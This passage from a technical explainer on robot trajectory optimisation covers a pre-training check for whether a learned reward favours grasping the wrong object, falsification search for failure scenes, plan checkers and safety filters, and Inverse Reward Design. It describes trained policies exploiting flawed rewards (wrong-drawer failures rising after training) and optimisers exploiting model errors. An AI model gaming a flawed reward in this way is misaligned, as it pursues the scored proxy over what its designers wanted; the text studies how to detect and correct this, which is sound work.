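where β sets the strength of that penalty. STOMP's weights have the same exponential form. If every run scored exactly its group's average and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Both groups grow at the expense of the low-scoring failures. When the optimisation is weak, a group grows exactly when its average reward is above the average of the runs it competes with.

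Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that an engineer can carry out before training:

1. Run the initial policy once in the test situations.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the reward.
4. Expect trouble if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they could replace.

In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other run. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the red cube. Decoy stacks were therefore compared only with correct stacks.

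Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies. The table's last column compares the change in wrong-object failures with the change under a reward based on the simulator's true outcome.

| Task and reward | Warning | Wrong-object failures, before and after | Difference from true reward (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | Yes | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
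| Drawer, Robometer's published training recipe | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, Robometer, another initial policy | Yes | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer, corrected Robometer | No | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, right cube in first position | Yes | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, right cube in second position | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, right cube first, two kinds of decoy | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
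| Stacking, right cube first, corrected Robometer | No | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

All nine predictions were correct, and Luo and colleagues made seven of them before training. But the studies cover only two tasks, and all but one use some form of Robometer, so they are not nine independent confirmations. The check also predicts the direction of the change better than its size. In the first drawer study, wrong-object failures scored 0.29 above the comparison group and rose by 11 points. In the stacking study with a warning, they scored only 0.12 above the comparison group but rose by 49 points.

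To compute the corrected reward, the program takes each simulated run, puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, renders the images again and scores the new images, so opening the wrong drawer earns nothing. On a real arm, with 120 trials for each policy or reward, wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.8% after training with the corrected reward.

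The check needs 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Luo and colleagues did not test hand-written costs, but an engineer could adapt the check to STOMP by labelling which of 100 random variations of a starting path tip the cup. If those variations have a lower average cost than all 100, the optimiser will probably move towards tipping it.

Training can also create behaviour that never appeared in the initial runs, and the comparison covers only labelled outcomes. If the arm had sometimes scratched the cabinet, the scratches would have been spread across all three groups and would not have shown up in any of the averages.

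### Searching for situations that produce bad plans

Falsification is a search for situations in which a system breaks a stated condition. An engineer might require a robot's hand to stay at least 5 cm from a vase, and have a program move the vase around in a simulator. If moving the vase a little to the left reduces the smallest clearance from 9 cm to 6 cm, the program moves it further left.

*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) describes two ways to search. Optimisation-based methods choose all the inputs for a run, simulate the whole run and use the result to choose the inputs for the next run. Planning-based methods build a run in short pieces and try different disturbances along the way, much as an RRT grows its branches. Existing studies typically use very simple scenarios, such as a car's cruise control.

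The search usually needs its own cost function. *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses a hand-written one that gives a lower cost to collisions with a low relative speed and a small area of contact. These collisions are near the boundary of the car's safe behaviour, because a small change in its driving would have prevented them. A search guided by clearance or collision speed does not target other kinds of failure, such as a spilled cup.

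The situations must also be realistic. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) calls the balance between exposing failures and staying plausible the central challenge. If a simulated vase can suddenly move into the arm's path, any planner will fail. A crash also doesn't prove that a planner did badly, since some crashes are unavoidable. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) therefore lists avoidable collisions as a criterion for deciding whether a planner has failed.

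In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a planner that reacts to other traffic failed in 8% of the generated scenes, compared with 1% of the scenes they were based on. The generated scenes are therefore harder, but these percentages don't estimate how often the planner would fail on the road.

Test scenes can also help to improve the weights. In *PlannerForge*, Gao, Müller and colleagues (2026) had a language model adjust the hand-set cost weights of Frenetix, a driving planner. Over 400 scenes, the success rate rose from 50.4% to 70.2%, and the collision rate fell from 19.0% to 8.4%. Only the weights changed, so the original weights caused many of the collisions. The language model returned the same settings in all 15 rounds, so it did not tailor them to a particular batch of scenes. However, the other vehicles followed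 fixed paths and did not react to the car, and Gao and colleagues leave tests with reacting traffic to future work.

The most extreme failure isn't always the most useful one to know about. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, give the example of a car that swerves badly when it meets a farm animal at 60 mph, which hardly matters if the car will only drive in New York City. Their method looks for situations that are both likely and show a behaviour the user has named. It samples them in proportion to

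probability of the situation × how strongly the behaviour appears

Suppose a vase stands at the edge of a shelf in one scene out of 1,000 and makes the arm's motion extremely jerky, with a score of 1. A vase in the middle appears in one scene out of ten and gives a score of 0.3. Multiplying each scene's frequency by its score gives 0.001 and 0.03, so the program shows the second situation 30 times as often. It finds such situations by making random changes to the current one. It always accepts a change that raises the product and has a 50% chance of accepting one that halves it. It corrects for any bias in the proposed changes, such as when a change is more likely to be proposed than its reverse.

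Zhou and colleagues used this on a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to reach under a divider on a table. One controller often failed, and when they sampled its most successful runs, all the targets were on the left. The arm's structure gave it less room on the right. They increased the clearance around the divider, and the controller then succeeded on both sides.

The controllers they tested did not include a trajectory optimiser like CHOMP, but the method only requires running a controller and measuring the result. One of its ready-made measures is speed near obstacles, which CHOMP's objective does not account for. An engineer could use the method to find ordinary kitchen scenes in which CHOMP moves the robot's hand quickly past a vase.

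Finding no failures is weak evidence of safety. If a thousand independent, randomly chosen scenes produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. A directed search doesn't support even that estimate, because its scenes aren't a random sample. Both methods also depend on the simulator, and they detect only the kinds of failure the user has defined, such as jerky motion or low clearance, though they can find these in unexpected places.

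### Checking each finished plan

Even a well-tested cost function can produce a bad plan in a new scene, so a separate program should check every plan before the robot moves. This program can be more accurate than the optimiser's own checks because it runs only once per plan. It can use the robot's detailed shape instead of approximating it with spheres, test many postures between waypoints, and confirm that every joint stays within its limits. Dai and colleagues wrote such a program for TrajOpt's paths.

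The spacing between tested postures determines what the checker can guarantee. Suppose no point on the robot travels more than 2 cm from one tested posture to the next. At any moment in between, each point is then within 1 cm of its position in one of the two postures. If the clearance is more than 1 cm in both, the robot can't touch a stationary obstacle while moving between them. Otherwise, the checker can test more postures in between or reject the plan.

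If a plan is rejected, the robot can plan again from a different starting path, try another kind of planner or stay where it is. The engineer should also keep the rejected plans to help find out whether the search or the cost function was at fault.

A safety filter keeps checking while the robot moves. It receives each command before the motors do, and replaces any command that could make a collision unavoidable. A simple filter limits the speed so that the robot can always stop in time. If the robot can brake at a rate a and the nearest obstacle in its path is at a distance d, the highest safe speed is

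v = √(2ad)

With a braking rate of 5 m/s² and an obstacle 8 cm away, the speed limit is about 0.89 m/s. If the planned speed is 1 m/s, the filter slows the hand down. A real filter also has to allow for reaction time and for people who move towards the robot. Stopping also has to be safe, which it isn't always for a walking robot in the middle of a step.

The checker and the planner should share as little as possible. If the optimiser has exploited an error in its model of the arm, a checker with a different model may catch it. But if both programs use the same camera, both will miss a glass door that the camera doesn't detect. A collision checker will also accept a path that turns a cup upside down unless someone has programmed it to check the tilt.

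A safety filter can also hide a poor cost function. If the filter has to brake on every second delivery, the robot may never hit anything, but the planner is still producing bad paths. Counting how often the filter intervenes would reveal this.

### Treating the written cost as evidence

All these checks are ways to correct the cost function before the robot uses it. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the robot itself allows for the possibility that the function is wrong. It treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In other situations, the reward may be very weak evidence of what the designer wants.

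Their main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward in the test setting)

where the average is over the behaviour that the written reward produces there, and β is now a measure of how good the designer is at writing rewards. From this, the robot works backwards to the probability of each possible true reward.

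Suppose an engineer designed a robot arm's cost function with no term for people and tested it in an empty workshop. The true weight on passing close to a person might be 0, 5 or 50. All three weights lead to the same paths there, so the tests don't make any of them less likely. In a kitchen, path A has a length of 4 and passes close to a person, while path B has a length of 6 and doesn't.

| True weight on passing a person | Cost of path A | Cost of path B |
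|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 50 | 54 | 6 |

A robot that minimises the cost as written chooses path A, but one that minimises the worst-case cost chooses path B, where that cost is 6, compared with 54 for path A.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world. The designer's map contained only dirt, grass and a target, but 5% of the robot's new map was lava. The robot that took the reward literally often crossed the lava, while the robot that allowed for mistakes in the reward mostly avoided it. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 sensor readings for each square. It still avoided lava when the reward depended directly on these readings. The results were worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for the target.

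Exact calculation is usually too slow, since the robot would have to plan with every reward the designer might have written. One shortcut is to plan with the written reward in the test setting, treat the result as a set of demonstrations and apply inverse optimal control. The more reliable the designer is assumed to be, the more demonstrations the result counts as.

Designers can also write a separate reward for each environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines these rewards, treating each as independent evidence of the true one. An engineer could then tune one cost for a shelf and another for a table, without having to find weights that suit both.

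Planning for the worst case makes a robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and an arm might similarly refuse a shorter route through a newly opened door. They expect robots will need to ask the designer about such cases. Their simple model of human error also does not allow for a designer who makes the same kind of mistake every time. In the formulation in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot must also know which rewards the designer could have chosen and how it would behave under each.

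The true reward must also be at least roughly a weighted sum of things the robot can measure. Lava produced unusual sensor readings, so some possible weights penalised it even though the designer had forgotten it. If a robot arm has no microphone and no model of its own noise, a loud path past a sleeping baby's room produces the same measurements as a quiet one, so any choice of weights gives both paths the same score.
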